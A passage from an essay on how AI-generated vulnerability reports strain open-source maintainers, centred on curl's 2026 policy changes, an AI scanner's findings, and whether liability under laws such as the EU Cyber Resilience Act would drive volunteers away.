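For several years, people had been sending the curl project worthless security reports written with AI. The project stopped paying rewards for reports at the end of January 2026. It also moved reporting from HackerOne, a platform for handling security reports privately, to GitHub. Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, called the move a mistake and reversed it from 1 March, but did not bring back the rewards.

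Around the same time, nearly all the new reports began to describe something real. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, calls this "high quality chaos" and dates it to about March. These reports took more work, because a maintainer can dismiss nonsense quickly but has to study an accurate report to decide whether the problem is a vulnerability, an ordinary bug or a gap in the documentation. By April, curl was getting reports at a little over twice the 2025 rate, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*.

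The maintainers took a break from vulnerability reports in July. Stenberg ignored the one report that arrived by private email. He wrote afterwards that the team had felt immediate relief and had gone back to reviewing features and tidying the documentation. Several other projects took similar breaks.

The break also accidentally tested whether companies would pay for uninterrupted support. Paying customers kept their support throughout July, so a worried company had a reason to sign up, but none did. Stenberg concluded that commercial users weren't worried. But large companies may be unable to approve a contract within a month, or the people who buy their software may not have heard about the break.

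Nobody yet knows whether attackers gained from curl's pause in accepting vulnerability reports in July. In the autumn, someone reported a flaw that curl rated as high severity, its first with that rating since 2023, and the project brought forward a release to fix it and 21 other flaws. If the finder had discovered the high-severity flaw in early July, curl would not have accepted the report until August.

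The curl team received about ten new security reports a day for several days in October, as Stenberg (2026) describes in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, wrote that the key maintainers were "brought to the brink". The team decided to handle low- and medium-severity flaws in public from 26 October and to keep only the serious ones private. Over 90% of recent submissions were below high severity, so the change covers most of the work. Each report still takes as long to handle, but Stenberg hopes more people will share the job.

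Stenberg admits that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws. The policy is still a better compromise than libxml2's 2025 policy, which exposed serious flaws as well as minor ones. Someone must also judge how severe each flaw is, which is easier for a project with several experienced maintainers than for libxml2's author.

### Forty-five findings in one email

Anthropic offers a free service that scans important open-source projects for security flaws. One of curl's maintainers signed the project up in late October, and on 5 November the project received an email listing 45 vulnerabilities.

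In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg reports that the maintainers confirmed five of the findings as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. The last had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have created the flaw it described.

Of the scanner's 45 findings, 41 were therefore real problems, but its reports overstated the severity of most of them. Many findings came with a suggested patch. Some patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to read a long report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open when Stenberg wrote. He welcomed the help but said curl might leave the service if it kept finding only trivial flaws.

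By then, the curl project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. It had fixed 215 in its whole history up to the 8.22.0 release a few months earlier.

### Whether a maintainer owes a reporter an answer

In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) questions the custom of giving vulnerability reports special treatment, which most of this work depends on. As the former lead of the security team for the programming language Go, Valsorda taught new members that they could ignore any feedback except a vulnerability report. The reasoning was that people who reported flaws gave the project rare knowledge and kept it from attackers, so they deserved a prompt answer and public credit.

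Valsorda thinks AI has removed both halves of that bargain. Maintainers and attackers can both run a model to find the flaws that strangers report, so the knowledge is no longer rare and secrecy protects less. Time from people who can tell which findings are real is now scarce, and a stranger's report doesn't provide it.

Stenberg agrees that others would have found most of the 45 flaws anyway, but still thinks curl can't ignore reports. A real vulnerability endangers users no matter who or what found it. curl has no legal duty to fix flaws, but some of its developers, unlike the parser's author, have contracts with customers that require secure releases. The project also has a reputation to protect.

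The two disagree more about how likely an attacker is to have already found the same flaw than about users. If that is likely, keeping a report private gains little time, and the maintainer should concentrate on repairs. curl's policy is based on the assumption that this is likely enough for minor flaws to be handled publicly, but it still keeps serious ones private.

### How large the flood is

Lawson reports 394% more CVEs in tracked projects than a year earlier, but that figure probably exaggerates the rise because it partly reflects wider indexing. The same report cites a NIST count in which submissions in the first three months of 2026 were only about a third higher than a year before. Lawson attributes part of the increase to scanning with AI. High-severity CVEs rose by 811%, but Lawson says nobody has yet separated the real dangers from the false alarms.

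curl's eleven pending repairs show that an AI tool can find problems faster than even an experienced team can fix them. From December 2027, the CRA will require manufacturers to tell maintainers about flaws, which may add to the backlog. If fifty manufacturers scan the robot's parser with similar AI models, its author could get fifty reports of the same flaw. Any fixes that come with the reports would help, but the author would still have to compare the patches and test one.

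Money can relieve this pressure, at least for a while. libexpat, another widely used XML parser, had also been on a "security vacation". The vacation ended on 1 August 2026, when the City of Munich began paying the maintainer, Sebastian Pipping, to work on the project for up to six months. For much of the previous ten years, Pipping had fitted libexpat around a job and a private life (Pipping 2026, *libexpat now funded by the City of Munich*). The first priority for the funded work was to fix five known vulnerabilities.

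### A package deleted over a login rule

The best-known protest against a host's rule happened in July 2022, after PyPI announced that maintainers of its most downloaded packages, about 1% of the total, would have to use two-factor authentication. The maintainer of one of these packages, atomicwrites, a small library that helps programs save files safely, objected to doing extra unpaid work so that companies could meet their own security requirements, then deleted the package and uploaded it again in the hope that the rule would not apply to a new package.

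Deleting the package also removed its older versions, and software that depended on them stopped installing. PyPI's staff restored the older versions. PyPI kept the rule and later extended it to everyone who uploads packages.

Nobody had threatened the maintainer with a lawsuit or a fine, though the episode is often cited as a warning about liability. It shows that even a small demand can provoke someone who feels that companies are taking advantage of them, and that one person's reaction can break other people's software. It is unclear how common this reaction is, because most of the maintainers who accepted the rule had no reason to write about it.

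Like hosts, the CVE programme sets rules for open-source projects. curl is authorised to issue CVE numbers for its own flaws, and before its July break it learned that this role requires an answer within 72 hours about some critical vulnerabilities. Stenberg decided to take the risk, and no such case arose. The programme also stops curl from dismissing minor flaws. If the project refuses a number for a real vulnerability, the finder can appeal and get one from somebody else, so the rule adds to the workload even though it carries no penalty.

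Ayala, Tung and Garcia (2024), in *A Mixed-Methods Study of Open-Source Software Maintainers On Vulnerability Management*, surveyed 80 maintainers of projects with published vulnerabilities and interviewed 22 of them. The main reasons maintainers gave for not using the optional security features on platforms such as GitHub were that they hadn't heard of them, found them hard to set up or thought them unnecessary, so resentment may not be the usual reason that maintainers neglect security tools. Some maintainers ignored vulnerability reports altogether, even though their projects had been vulnerable before.

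The maintainers most wanted help with sorting reports and setting up the features, and money for security work. That supports treating workload as the main problem. But the study looked at optional features, so its results can't be used to predict how people would react to compulsory ones. The sample was also unlikely to include anyone who had already given up their project.

### What volunteers say about the law

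The Linux Foundation's January 2026 survey asked 109 non-commercial developers about the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA). The Act exempts nearly all of these developers, but only 27% thought it didn't apply to their contributions. Another 61% were unsure whether it could, and 13% believed it did.

Lawson also asked whether the Act's possible effects made them reconsider contributing. The 2025 survey had put the same question to 126 developers.

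| Answer | January 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Will continue as usual | 58% | 58% |
| Concerned, but will continue for now | 25% | 22% |
| Thinking about reducing or stopping | 5% | 6% |
| Don't know | 16% | 15% |

This is the most direct evidence about liability, or at least the fear of it, and it suggests most volunteers would stay. The 6% is only six or seven people. Even with a random sample of this size, the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 13%, and this sample was not random. Even 6% could be serious if it included the only maintainers of important components.

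Answers like these are only stated intentions. People who say they're thinking of stopping often carry on, and someone who planned to continue may quit after one letter from a lawyer. A better study would follow the same developers for several years and record who stopped releasing software. For now, researchers could use Lawson's public dataset to check whether the people who believe the Act applies to them are also the ones thinking of leaving, though that group has only about 14 members.

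If the fear rests on a misunderstanding, clear information should reduce it. In 2026, 59% of respondents said such information would reassure them, down from 75% a year earlier, and 36% said it would depend on the guidance. The survey took place before the Commission published its draft guidance in March and the final version in July, so the next survey may show whether the guidance helped.

The information available to volunteers is sometimes inexact. An Eclipse Foundation summary of a panel for maintainers correctly says that most volunteer projects are outside the Act and that donations alone don't change this. But it says that maintainers face no fines unless they are manufacturers or stewards. Stewards are exempt from fines too, so a nervous reader could worry more than the law justifies.

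### What happened under an earlier law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), enforced since 2018, offers a partial preview of how volunteer maintainers might respond to pressure over AI safety. It puts duties on whoever controls or processes personal data, not on someone merely because they wrote a library used for that purpose. Franke, Brantly and colleagues (2024) studied how the law nonetheless affected open-source projects in *An Exploratory Mixed-Methods Study on General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) Compliance*.

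One study surveyed 56 developers and compared 15,731 proposed code changes that mentioned the GDPR with the same number of other changes. The GDPR changes involved significantly more coding and reviewing. Developers mostly viewed the law negatively and rarely consulted lawyers. They complained of the cost, the time and the difficulty of knowing whether they had complied.

In both the study and the curl case, people did extra work, or came under pressure to do it, because their users had legal duties. An exemption for volunteers doesn't prevent that. The study's comparison is rough, because a change that adds a privacy feature may simply be bigger than an average change. The researchers also didn't set out to measure how many developers left. They studied people who had done the work, so they would have missed anyone who quit to avoid it.

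### Whether liability itself drives volunteers away

Wellnhofer complained about unpaid work, the curl team took a month off because it was getting too many reports, and the atomicwrites maintainer objected to a login rule. None of the maintainers described here left because of legal liability, so these cases can't support the claim that liability would empty open-source projects of volunteers.

They can't refute it either, because none of these people faced the kind of liability that critics fear. The CRA and the Product Liability Directive both exempt volunteers. Choi thinks negligence claims are possible in the United States, but that risk is theoretical and unlikely to change what most developers do.

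Developers of open-source software have faced at least one large lawsuit. In 2021, Tulip Trading, a company linked to the Australian computer scientist Craig Wright, sued in England several developers of Bitcoin's software. The company said hackers had cut off its access to a large amount of bitcoin, and that the developers had a duty to write code to return the coins. In 2023, the Court of Appeal allowed the claim to go to trial. Tulip Trading dropped it in 2024, after another court found that Wright had lied about being Bitcoin's inventor.

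No court decided whether the Bitcoin developers owed the company anything, and the claim was about code they had declined to write, not a defect in code they had published. Bitcoin is also unusual because of the money at stake. But the case shows that a developer can spend years as a defendant without anyone establishing that they did something wrong. The cost of a lawyer could be enough to make a volunteer who earns nothing from a parser stop maintaining it, even if the volunteer would win. A law that made people liable for the code they release would therefore have to exempt volunteers clearly enough for a judge to dismiss such a claim at the start.
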